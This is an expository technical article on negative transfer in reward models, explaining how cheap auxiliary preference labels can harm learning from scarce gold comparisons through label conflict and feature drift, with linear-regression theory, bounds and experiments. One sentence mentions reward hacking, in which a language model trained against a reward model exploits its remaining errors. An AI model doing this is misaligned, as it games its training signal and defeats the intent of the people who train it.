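# Negative transfer in reward models trained on auxiliary and gold preferences

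## What is negative transfer, and how could preference data cause it?

In machine learning, negative transfer occurs when training a model on one task makes it worse at another. It usually appears when developers have few examples of their target task and many of a similar one. They train one model on both sets and expect what it learns from the larger set to carry over. It often does, but sometimes the model performs worse on the target task than one trained only on the few target examples.

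Reward models are at risk of negative transfer because of where their training data comes from. A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which gradually shifts the model towards answers that score highly. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better one. The most trusted comparisons are expensive, so developers often add cheaper ones from crowd workers or other language models.

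### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model. A developer takes an existing language model and keeps its backbone, the large network that turns text into a list of numbers called features. The developer then adds a small output layer, the head, which computes a single score as a weighted sum of the features. Training adjusts both the backbone and the head.

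The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison follows directly:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

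Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% probability of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 if the label favours A and 0.73 if it favours B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore pushes the scores almost three times as hard as one that confirms it, which matters when the training data contains sources that disagree.

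### Gold preferences are scarce and auxiliary ones plentiful

Gold preferences are the trusted comparisons that define what the reward model should learn, such as physicians' judgements of medical answers. In some experiments, a large reward model replaces the experts so that researchers can generate as many gold labels as they need. Auxiliary preferences are comparisons from any other source. Some concern a different objective, such as when a developer adds harmlessness judgements to the training data for a helpfulness reward model. Others are proxy preferences, which are meant to stand in for the gold ones but follow a different reward function. For example, a crowd worker who was asked to favour accurate answers might favour longer ones instead.

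Price explains most of the imbalance. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a language model. Lambert's 2026 estimates are a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, for a human comparison and under a cent for a label from a strong language model. Human data also takes longer to get. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, part of the early batches goes to waste, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

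Dataset sizes reflect this. The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) draws on two public sets of human judgements, with 10,000 and 40,000 comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons from public collections, most of them without any human label. But in an early version of that project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not outperform the team's starting model.

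In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model label the same pairs again. Their data also included 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. One of their targets was a curated set of comparisons on difficult specialist prompts, with 3,000 examples for learning and 547 for testing. The potential auxiliary data outnumbered the gold data by about a hundred to one.

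Cheap labels also contain different kinds of error from expensive ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Adding more data tends to average out noise but not bias.

### One head, several heads or separate models

A developer with gold and auxiliary comparisons has to decide how much of the network the two sources will share.

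- **One backbone, one head.** All comparisons go into one pool, and every answer gets one score. This is the simplest arrangement and needs no record of which source a comparison came from.
- **One backbone, several heads.** Each source has its own head on top of shared features. After training, the developer keeps the gold head and can discard the others. The general name for this design is hard parameter sharing.
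- **Separate models.** Each source or objective has its own backbone and its own head.

The categories in the list can overlap in practice. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but Meta trained each on a mixture of data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of safety and open-source data, while 10% of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data. Negative transfer can therefore still occur in separate models if each one trains on a mixture.

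### Transfer gain, and weak and strong negative transfer

We can judge whether auxiliary data helped by comparing the jointly trained model with a gold-only baseline, a model trained only on the gold comparisons. The transfer gain is the jointly trained model's performance on the gold task minus the baseline's. Negative transfer means that the transfer gain is below zero.

The gain depends on how heavily the auxiliary data counts. In joint training the total loss is usually

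total loss = gold loss + λ × auxiliary loss

where λ is a positive weight that the developer chooses. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, use this weight to distinguish two degrees of the problem. Weak negative transfer occurs when the transfer gain is below zero at a given λ. Strong negative transfer occurs when the gain is below zero at every positive λ, so that no choice of weight can rescue the auxiliary data.

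Their illustration uses DomainNet, an image recognition dataset of about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six visual styles, including photographs, paintings and quick doodles from an online drawing game. With paintings as the target and a mixture of other styles as the auxiliary task, the transfer gain was positive at small auxiliary weights and turned negative as the weight grew. With doodles as the target, it was negative throughout. In another comparison, which used a larger network and weighted all six styles equally, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.2% on paintings and from 73.0% to 50.8% on doodles, but rose from 77.6% to 78.0% on clip art. Of the 30 pairings of one target style with one auxiliary style at equal weight, 23 showed negative transfer.

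"Strong" here refers to the range of weights, not the size of the harm. As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into gold-only training, so the transfer gain should also approach zero. An experiment can show only that the gain was negative at each weight the researchers tried. Whether transfer is negative also depends on the training method. Jiang and colleagues report that their algorithm, which repeatedly merges a jointly trained copy of the model with a target-only copy, avoided the harm in all 30 pairs.

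Whether a target task suffers negative transfer also depends on which task it is trained with. In *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) took a dataset with 51 classification tasks and paired a target with each of the other 50 in turn, using a shared backbone with a separate output layer for each task. Each of the four targets they report gained from some partners and lost from others.

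### Two routes to harm

Preference data can damage a reward model through label conflict or feature drift, which call for different remedies. In label conflict, a single head has to fit labels that contradict each other. In feature drift, each source has its own head, but the shared features become less useful for the gold task.

Label conflict can make a reward model rank a pair incorrectly. Suppose the gold label favors A over B, but three auxiliary labels for the same pair, each with weight λ, favor B. A single head can give each answer only one score, so the total Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability that A wins equals A's share of the weighted labels, 1/(1 + 3λ). At λ = 1 this is 0.25, and the model ranks B above A. Below λ = 1/3 the model ranks the pair correctly, but its predicted probability for A is lower than it would be with the gold label alone. Real datasets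 seldom contain the same pair twice, but the conflict still arises because similar pairs have similar features and so receive similar scores.

The same sum shows why bias is worse than noise. If 60% of the auxiliary labels favour A, A's share stays above one half however many of them the developer adds, so the ranking doesn't change. An auxiliary source can reverse the ranking on a recognisable type of pair only if it disagrees with the gold labels on that type more often than it agrees. A language model that consistently prefers long answers does this on pairs where the shorter answer is better. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their movements, where a single reward model fitted to conflicting preferences has to average incompatible signals.

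Separate heads remove this conflict. Suppose an auxiliary source reverses every gold judgement. Training a single head on both sources would make its gold predictions worse, but a separate auxiliary head can use the gold head's weights with the signs flipped, so both heads rely on the same features. The auxiliary source may even help, because its comparisons train the backbone to represent the features that matter.

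Separate heads cannot protect the features in the shared backbone. For example, physicians might supply the gold comparisons and reward correct dosages, while crowd workers supply a hundred times as many comparisons and reward a friendly tone. Even if the two groups never disagree on a pair, most of the training signal that reaches the backbone concerns tone, and the features that distinguish a right dosage from a wrong one may weaken or never form. The gold head can only weigh the features it receives, and the few gold comparisons may not be enough to restore the missing ones. The risk depends on the backbone, since a network with billions of parameters may have room for both kinds of features, while a small one may have to lose some of one kind to represent the other.

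A model with one backbone and one head can suffer both kinds of damage. Models that share no parameters and no data can suffer neither, but they also lose any benefit of sharing. This suggests a simple diagnostic, which is to give each source its own head. If the harm disappears, label conflict was the likely cause, and if it persists, the features are probably responsible. Evidence from fully separate models is harder to interpret. *Llama 2* attributes the better performance of each reward model on its own domain to a tension between helpfulness and safety that "may confuse the reward model". Those two models differ in backbone, head and data mixture, so comparing them cannot identify which kind of damage was responsible. The same report found no negative transfer from the open-source preference data that Meta added.

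### What a fair test requires

A transfer gain is the difference in performance between two trained models, so training either one carelessly can create or hide a gain. The gold-only baseline is easier to neglect. Settings that work well for a large mixture may work badly for a small gold set. Meta, for instance, trained its reward models for one pass over the data in batches of 512 pairs. With 3,000 gold comparisons, that recipe would give the baseline about six updates, and almost any auxiliary data would look helpful by comparison. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate and training length separately for the baseline. It also requires tuning λ for the joint model, because a fixed λ of 1 can make usable auxiliary data look harmful.

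Both models need the same gold data, including the comparisons used to choose λ or decide when to stop training. By default, Driss and colleagues give all methods the same 100 comparisons for deciding when to stop, and keep these separate from the target and test sets. The baseline also matters. Their method of weighting examples cut the loss on science and coding comparisons by 15% relative to unweighted training on the Arena data. Because both methods use auxiliary data, this result doesn't show how either compares with training on gold data alone.

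Chance can also produce false gains. When Liu and colleagues let language models filter their added data, the average score rose by 0.1 points, which they say may be within the randomness of training. In the same project, reward models trained on three similar samples of data differed by up to 0.6 points. Measuring small effects therefore requires several runs with different random seeds, preferably the same seeds for the two models being compared. The test set adds uncertainty too. With 547 comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, although scoring both models on the same comparisons usually reduces the uncertainty about their difference.

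The test must use gold comparisons that neither model has seen. Meta set aside 1,000 from each batch of annotations for this purpose. Accuracy on the auxiliary source can't replace this test, because *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports gains on one source's test data that did not carry over to other preferences. Even if a reward model is accurate on gold comparisons, a language model trained against its scores may still exploit its remaining errors, which is known as reward hacking.

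Whether transfer counts as negative can also depend on the measure. In the example of one gold label against three contrary ones, a weight of λ = 0.2 keeps the pair in the right order but lowers the predicted probability of the gold answer to 0.63. Accuracy on that pair matches the baseline's, but the Bradley–Terry loss is clearly worse.

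## When does data from a second task help, in models simple enough to solve?

Nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether added data will help a large neural network, but linear regression is simple enough to allow it. It models each label as a weighted sum of the input's features plus random noise, and a formula gives the best-fitting weights. Researchers can therefore calculate the transfer gain for any amount of auxiliary data without running an experiment.

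A linear reward model is close to this setting, since the score difference between two answers is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. But it is trained on which answer won instead of on numerical labels, so the trade-off behind the regression thresholds probably carries over to preference data, but the exact thresholds don't.

Suppose the target task has n₂ examples, the auxiliary task has n₁, and every input has p features. The true weights are β₂ for the target task and β₁ for the auxiliary task, and the label noise has variance σ². With preference data, β₂ might describe how much physicians value each feature of an answer, and β₁ how much crowd workers value it. Under model shift, β₁ and β₂ differ. Under covariate shift, the features have different distributions in the two tasks.

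### A wide enough backbone transfers nothing

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies a linear version of hard parameter sharing. The backbone is a matrix B that compresses the p features into r numbers, and the head for task i is a list Aᵢ of r weights, so the model predicts task i with the weights B·Aᵢ. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors on all tasks.

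The width r determines whether the tasks can affect each other. With two tasks and a backbone of width two, one column of B can hold the weights fitted to the first task alone, and the other can hold the weights fitted to the second task alone. The head (1, 0) selects the first column, and the head (0, 1) selects the second. Each task then has its lowest possible training error, so no other choice of B can reduce the total. Joint training gives the target task exactly the model it would have had alone, and the transfer gain is zero. The same construction works whenever r is at least the number of tasks.

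A reward model's backbone produces thousands of features and serves perhaps a handful of preference sources. With separate heads, a backbone this wide makes it possible to avoid negative transfer but does not guarantee it, because the result describes only the exact minimum of the training loss, and even there it settles the target's predictions only if there is enough target data to determine them. A real reward model has far more parameters than gold comparisons, so many different backbones fit the gold training data equally well, and the auxiliary data influences which of them training finds. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

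Widening the backbone also doesn't help a model with a single head, because the model still has one set of combined weights for the data from both sources.

### What sharing saves and what it costs

At width one, B is a single list of p weights and each head is a single number. A head can rescale the shared weights or flip their sign, but it can't otherwise change their direction. The same B can therefore fit both tasks if β₁ and β₂ point in the same or exactly opposite directions, as when an auxiliary source reverses every gold judgement. In any other case, B can't fit both tasks exactly.

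*Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much error the compromise adds. It shows that if β₁ and β₂ have a large part in common, the two heads come out almost equal, so joint training amounts to pooling the data and fitting one regression. The journal version, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), analyses the pooled regression directly, so its results also describe the linear counterpart of a reward model with a single head.

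Let X₁ and X₂ be the tables of inputs for the two tasks, with one row per example, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the noise in their labels. Write S₁ for X₁ᵀX₁ and S₂ for X₂ᵀX₂. These matrices measure how much data each task supplies about every combination of features. The pooled estimate of the weights differs from the true target weights β₂ by

(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ S₁ (β₁ − β₂) + (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ (X₁ᵀε₁ + X₂ᵀε₂)

The term with β₁ − β₂ is a systematic pull towards the auxiliary task. The term with ε₁ and ε₂ is the effect of noisy labels. The quantity of interest is the excess risk, which is the model's average squared error on new target examples minus the noise that no model could predict. It splits into two matching parts, where Σ₂ is the covariance matrix of the target's features:

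bias = ‖Σ₂^(1/2) (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ S₁ (β₁ − β₂)‖²

variance = σ² × trace[Σ₂ (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹]

Without auxiliary data, S₁ is zero, so the bias is also zero and only the variance remains. Auxiliary data reduces the variance because more examples average out more noise, but it introduces bias whenever the two tasks have different true weights. Transfer is negative when the added bias exceeds the reduction in variance.

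The formulas become simpler if the features are uncorrelated, have variance one and follow the same normal distribution in both tasks. Let D be the squared distance between β₁ and β₂. In this case D is also the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions on a new input. For large samples,

variance ≈ σ²p / (n₁ + n₂ − p)

bias ≈ D × [ (n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² + p·n₁·n₂ / ((n₁ + n₂)² (n₁ + n₂ − p)) ]

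The first term in the brackets usually dominates. If 75% of the pooled examples are auxiliary, the estimate on average lies three quarters of the way from β₂ to β₁. The other term corrects for the limited number of examples per feature. Both formulas hold in the limit where sample sizes and feature counts grow in proportion, but Yang and colleagues find that they closely match the measured risk in simulations with 100 features.

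### Three regimes in one example

The main example of Yang and colleagues has p = 100 features, n₂ = 300 target examples and noise with standard deviation σ = 1/2. The true weights of each task are a shared part plus a random part of its own. A parameter μ sets the size of the random parts, so that D is about 2μ². Regression on the target data alone has an excess risk of σ²p/(n₂ − p) = 0.25 × 100/200 = 0.125. Putting other values of μ and n₁ into the formulas gives these excess risks on the target task:

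| Difference between tasks (μ) | No auxiliary data | n₁ = 100 | n₁ = 300 | n₁ = 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.180 |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.169 | 0.245 |
| 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.172 | 0.266 | 0.405 |

When μ is below 0.25, any amount of auxiliary data helps. At μ = 0.20, for example, the risk is lowest at around 700 examples, but using more than that still gives lower risk than using none. When μ is between 0.25 and about 0.433, the data helps up to a limit and harms beyond it. That limit is about 836 examples at μ = 0.30 and about 319 at μ = 0.35. When μ is above about 0.433, as at μ = 0.45, every amount harms.

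The lower boundary is the value of μ at which unlimited auxiliary data would neither help nor hurt. With unlimited data, the variance disappears and the model learns β₁ exactly, so its remaining error on the target is D = 2μ². This equals the target-only risk of 0.125 when μ = 0.25. Below that value, β₁ predicts the target better than a noisy estimate of the target's own parameters does, even though β₁ is slightly wrong for the target. Smaller amounts of auxiliary data don't hurt either. Yang and colleagues show that the sign of the transfer gain depends on a quadratic expression in n₁, which cannot change sign in this regime.

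The upper boundary is the value of μ at which the first auxiliary example stops reducing the error. Adding that example to the 300 target examples reduces the variance by about σ²p/(n₂ − p)² = 0.000625 and raises the bias by about 2μ²p/(n₂(n₂ − p)) = μ²/300. The two changes cancel when μ² = 0.1875, or μ ≈ 0.433. Above this value, the first example increases the error, and further examples increase it more.

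At both boundaries, the disagreement between the tasks, D, equals a measure of the target-only model's error. At the lower boundary, that measure is the model's excess risk, 0.125. At the upper boundary, it is the model's squared error on a new label, including noise, which is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. An auxiliary source that disagrees with the target can therefore still be useful, but only if the disagreement is smaller than the target-only model's error.

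The three regimes hold if there are at least three target examples per feature. With fewer, auxiliary data can hurt at first and then help. If p = 100, n₂ = 150 and D = 0.76, the formulas imply that the first auxiliary example hurts slightly, but 50 of them reduce the risk from 0.50 to 0.44. A disappointing result from a small trial would then be a poor guide to the result of a larger one.

Collecting more target data can make helpful auxiliary data harmful. Suppose μ = 0.20 and the number of target examples grows from 300 to 1,000. The target-only risk falls from 0.125 to about 0.028, and adding auxiliary data now helps only up to about 478 auxiliary examples. A developer whose gold set has grown therefore can't rely on an old test in which the auxiliary data helped.

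### The weight changes the answer

These thresholds assume an auxiliary weight of λ = 1, so an auxiliary example counts as much as a target example. For small λ, the reduction in variance is proportional to λ, while the bias is proportional to λ². Some small positive weight therefore always reduces the risk, however much the tasks differ. At μ = 0.45, where unweighted auxiliary data hurts in every amount, the best weight with unlimited auxiliary data gives an excess risk of about 0.088, compared with 0.125 with target data alone. At this weight, all the auxiliary data together counts for about as much as 62 target examples.

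By Jiang and colleagues' definitions, the pooled linear model can show weak but never strong negative transfer. Their results for doodles, which were negative at every weight they tried, must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out or from weights that were all too large.

The best weight depends on how much the tasks differ, which a developer rarely knows. A cruder choice is to either pool all the data or discard the auxiliary data, whichever does better on the target. Yang and colleagues prove that when the two datasets are of comparable size, the worst-case risk of this choice is within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. The choice can meet that guarantee and still miss an improvement like the reduction from 0.125 to 0.088. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) extends the analysis to several auxiliary tasks,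 each with its own weight, and studies how to choose the weights.

With several tasks, one might also look for a compromise in the width of the backbone. Yang and colleagues consider t tasks that have the same n inputs but different labels. For uncorrelated features with variance one, a backbone of width r gives an average excess risk of approximately

(1 − r/t) × μ² + (r/t) × σ²p/(n − p)

This is a weighted average of μ², the error from ignoring the tasks' differences, and σ²p/(n − p), the error from learning each task alone. As the width grows, the risk moves linearly from one towards the other, so the best choice is always either to share a single direction or to share nothing. This linearity depends on the tasks differing from each other at random. If they fell into a few groups, a width equal to the number of groups could work better.

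### When the inputs differ but the rule does not

Under pure covariate shift, the two tasks have the same true weights and only their inputs differ. For example, physicians and crowd workers might value the same features but compare answers to different kinds of questions. The bias is zero and auxiliary data always reduces the variance, so pooling the data in linear regression cannot cause negative transfer, though the shift does affect how much the auxiliary data helps.

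A mismatch between the auxiliary and target inputs doesn't always make the auxiliary data less useful. Yang and colleagues compare auxiliary data whose inputs match the target's with data in which half of the features vary more and the other half vary correspondingly less. The mismatched data gives the lower risk when there are fewer auxiliary than target examples, and the matched data does when there are more.

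A simplified calculation shows why. Regression learns more about a feature from inputs in which it varies widely. Suppose one feature's standard deviation in the auxiliary data is twice as large as in the target data and another's is half as large. Each auxiliary example is then worth four target examples for learning about one feature and a quarter of an example for learning about the other. The variance for each feature is roughly proportional to one divided by its effective number of examples:

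| Auxiliary examples, with 300 target examples | Effective examples per feature, matched inputs | Effective examples per feature, mismatched inputs | Effect of the mismatch on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 and 400 | 700 and 325 | about 10% lower |
| 300 | 600 and 600 | 1,500 and 375 | none |
| 1,000 | 1,300 and 1,300 | 4,300 and 550 | about 33% higher |

With 100 auxiliary examples, the neglected feature loses little because the target data already covers it, while the other feature gains a lot. With 1,000 auxiliary examples, the neglected feature loses more than half of its effective examples. The other feature gains thousands, but they can't make up for that loss because its variance was already low.

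The reversal also depends on what is held fixed in the comparison. Yang and colleagues hold the product of the stretching factors at one, so doubling one feature's spread means halving another's. The squared factors are then 4 and 1/4, which sum to more than the 2 for matched inputs, so the mismatched examples carry more information in total. If the sum of the squared factors is fixed instead, the same risk formula implies that mismatched inputs never beat matched ones. Reward models usually have large auxiliary sets, where the mismatch does harm under either constraint.

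Covariate shift is riskier when the tasks' true weights also differ. Wu and colleagues simulated a target task and two possible auxiliary tasks. Both auxiliary tasks had the same true weights, which were close to the target's (a cosine of about 0.96). The inputs of one varied mostly along the same directions as the target's, while the inputs of the other varied mostly along different directions. The task with matching inputs helped, but the other hurt at first and began to help only when it had many more examples, because each example gave little information about the weights that mattered to the target. Wu and colleagues also propose a score for how similar two tasks' inputs are.

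More auxiliary data helps in this simulation but eventually did harm in the earlier example, because the data has a different limitation in each case. In the simulation, the auxiliary rule is nearly right but each data point is uninformative, so having more of them helps. In the earlier example, each data point is informative, but the two tasks follow different rules, and more data can't remove that difference.

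### Does the curve appear in trained networks?

Yang and colleagues looked for the same patterns in neural networks that classify short texts using hard parameter sharing. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences and identifying question types. They kept 1,000 target examples and varied the auxiliary set from 100 to 3,000. In the cases they illustrated, target accuracy first rose and then fell as the auxiliary set grew, as in the linear model when the tasks are moderately different.

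They also tested the prediction about covariate shift by inserting a trainable matrix between each task's inputs and the backbone, so that training could align the inputs. Averaged over 15 pairs of tasks, the accuracy gain from alignment grew with the ratio of auxiliary to target data, reaching 4% at three to one. This fits the theory, although the extra matrix also gives each task more parameters of its own.

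A more extreme imbalance appears in Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*. The dataset has 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity but only 800 of hardness. Kang trained a small network with a shared backbone and separate heads, and varied the number of resistivity samples. The measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in hardness that the model explains:

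| Resistivity samples | R² for hardness (mean ± standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 ± 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 ± 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 ± 0.030 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 ± 0.045 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 ± 0.095 |

The fall at the end is large and clearly negative transfer. The peak at 5,000 is less clearly positive transfer, because Kang reports two different results for networks trained on hardness alone. In the main comparison, the hardness-only network reached 0.832, which would make the peak a gain of 0.034. In a later experiment, a network trained from scratch on hardness reached 0.868, which would mean that resistivity data never helped.

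Kang attributes the fall mainly to the imbalance between the datasets. Another experiment by Kang suggests that joint training contributed more to the fall than the resistivity data itself did. Kang trained a backbone on all the resistivity data, froze it and trained only a hardness head. This reached 0.860, so features learned from resistivity alone contained almost everything needed to predict hardness. Joint training on the same data reached only 0.668.

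The weighting is one likely cause. To compensate for the imbalance, Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65, which made the gradients unstable whenever a hardness sample appeared. In later experiments with a weight of 10, joint training on all the data reached 0.761. The alloy curve therefore has the shape the linear model predicts, but probably for partly different reasons. The linear model assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, so it can't represent unstable training.

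*Features Are Fate*, a theoretical study of deep linear networks, proves that transfer outperforms training from scratch when the pretrained features represent the target task well. Kang's resistivity features, from the frozen backbone, came close to meeting this condition, but they only roughly matched the network trained from scratch.

### A general bound and its joint-error term

The linear results are exact but rely on strong assumptions about the data. Another line of theory assumes much less and proves bounds, which are guarantees that the error will not exceed some value. The best known is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers any task with two possible labels, including the choice of the better of two answers. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it guarantees for every classifier under consideration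 that

target error ≤ auxiliary error + ½ × divergence + joint error

An error is the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong. The divergence measures how different the two tasks' inputs are, counting only differences that could affect classifiers of the chosen type. A developer can approximate it without labels by training a separate classifier to tell auxiliary inputs from target inputs, since the divergence is larger when the inputs are easier to tell apart.

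The joint error is the lowest total error, auxiliary plus target, that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. It is small if one classifier works well for both tasks. The bound holds even if no such classifier exists, but the joint error is then large and the guarantee is weak. The remaining assumptions are that the examples are independent draws from each task's distribution and that the set of classifiers has limited complexity. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way.

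For proxy preferences, the joint error may be the most important term. Suppose crowd workers and physicians judge the same pairs of answers and disagree on 30% of them. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. But any prediction on a disputed pair contradicts one of the two groups, so the joint error is at least 0.30. A reward model that reproduced the crowd workers' labels perfectly would be wrong on 30% of the physicians' labels. Measuring the joint error requires gold labels, because the prompts and answers are the same in both datasets and unlabelled data can't show the disagreement.

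Estimating the joint error requires target labels, and with enough of those there would be no need for auxiliary data. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and in their experiments on Amazon product reviews they treat the joint error as negligible. That is reasonable for sentiment, because many words of praise and complaint are the same across products, but much less reasonable when raters want different things from an answer. Bounds designed for proxy preferences make further assumptions about how the proxy and gold reward functions relate.

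A related bound covers training on both kinds of data, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the auxiliary error. Raising α reduces the penalty for the mismatch between the tasks but makes the result depend more on the small target sample. The α that minimizes the bound depends on the VC dimension d and on A, which combines half the divergence, the joint error and a sampling term. Once there are more than d/A² target examples, the bound is tightest at α = 1, which means ignoring the auxiliary data even if there is an infinite amount of it.

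For their reviews, Ben-David and colleagues use d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which puts the threshold at about 3,130 target examples. That value of A leaves out the joint error, and adding one of 0.30 would lower the threshold to about 1,550. In tests with clothing reviews as the target, the α that minimised their approximate bound also gave a low measured error.

### Diverse auxiliary tasks

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) assumes that one backbone supplies the features for every task, including the target, and that each task adds its own simple head. This requires less than a single rule that fits both tasks, and it is closer to a reward model with separate heads. Many auxiliary tasks can then jointly determine the backbone, so the target data only has to train a new head, which takes far fewer examples.

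The guarantee also requires the auxiliary tasks to be diverse: together, they must depend on all the features that the target might need. Ten sources that all reward friendliness and length would not train the backbone to represent correct dosages, however many comparisons they contain. A single large auxiliary source is therefore a weak basis for such a guarantee, even if its labels never contradict the gold ones.

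The assumption of a common backbone excludes the case in which different tasks need different features and the network has too little capacity for all of them. The theory therefore explains how auxiliary data can help, but not when competition for features makes it harmful.

### Why upper bounds cannot prove negative transfer

These general results are all upper bounds on the error. Proving negative transfer requires a lower bound on the joint model's error that is higher than the target-only model's error. An upper bound on the joint model's error isn't enough, because the true error may be far below it. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for calculating the risks precisely.

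The proven bound on the error can be much larger than the actual error. Wu and colleagues prove that with enough auxiliary data, the relative error in the target's weights is at most 6c plus a term for noise. Here c is the sine of the angle between the two tasks' true weights, multiplied by a number that is at least one and grows as the target's inputs become more uneven. In their simulation, the cosine of that angle is 0.96, so the sine is 0.28. If the target's inputs were perfectly even, the bound would still be 1.68 before adding noise, which is worse than the relative error of 1 from setting every weight to zero. In the simulation, however, the auxiliary task helped when its inputs matched the target's.

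Beyond the threshold of 3,130 target examples, auxiliary data loosens the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but the actual error may still fall. In the linear model, the error does fall if the weight on the auxiliary data is small enough.

Proving positive transfer requires an upper bound on the joint model's error and a lower bound on the target-only model's error. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* gives a sufficient condition for auxiliary data to help linear networks with a shared layer. The condition is not necessary, so auxiliary data that fails it may still help.

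## Can one tell in advance which auxiliary data will help?

In the linear model, a formula gives the transfer gain, but it requires the true weights of both tasks, which nobody knows for real preferences. One can instead train with and without the auxiliary data and compare the results. This takes one extra training run for a single source, but ten sources form 1,023 combinations. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of task relatedness that require less computation. Some use only the inputs, while others need dozens of training runs.

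### Comparing the inputs

The covariance similarity score of Wu and colleagues measures whether two tasks' inputs vary along the same directions. For each task, one computes the matrix XᵀX from the table of inputs and keeps its leading directions, enough to cover 99% of its singular values. Write U for the directions kept and D for the diagonal matrix that holds the amount of variation along each. Then

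score = ‖(U₁D₁^(1/2))ᵀ U₂D₂^(1/2)‖ / (‖U₁D₁^(1/2)‖ × ‖U₂D₂^(1/2)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the tasks share no directions and can't exceed one. For a reward model, the natural input is the difference between the backbone's features for the two answers. The score then costs one pass of the data through the backbone and no training.

Like the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the score ignores the labels, so it can't detect model shift.

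It is also an imperfect measure of covariate shift. Suppose the target's inputs vary along two features, with variances of 4 and 1. An auxiliary task with the same variances scores 0.82. One whose inputs vary only along the first feature scores 0.89, although the model can learn nothing about the second feature from it.

### Training the tasks in pairs

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured how well what networks learned on one visual task transferred to another, across 26 tasks. The resulting map let them solve a set of ten tasks with about two thirds fewer labelled examples than separate training needs, at nearly the same performance. In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) estimated task relationships with less compute by comparing the trained networks' features instead of running the transfers.

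In those studies, a network learns one task first and another afterwards. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) instead trained tasks jointly, using the Taskonomy images and five tasks: labelling the objects in an image (segmentation), estimating depth, estimating which way each surface faces (normals), finding keypoints and finding edges. The benefit of joint training did not correlate with the sequential transfer that Zamir and colleagues had measured (r = −0.12 over ten pairs). A task that is a good starting point for another is therefore not necessarily a good partner in joint training.

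The results also depended on the size of the network and the amount of data. The table shows how much better or worse each target performed than when a network of half the size learned it alone:

| Target | Trained with | Small network, 3.9 million images | Large network, 3.9 million images | Large network, 200,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Normals | +8.5% | +10.8% | +8.3% |
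| Normals | Segmentation | −11.3% | −2.8% | −6.0% |
| Segmentation | Depth | +4.2% | +1.7% | −12.6% |
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |

Some relationships were stable, such as the benefit of normals to segmentation, but others changed sign. Over all 20 combinations of target and partner, the results for the small and large networks were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

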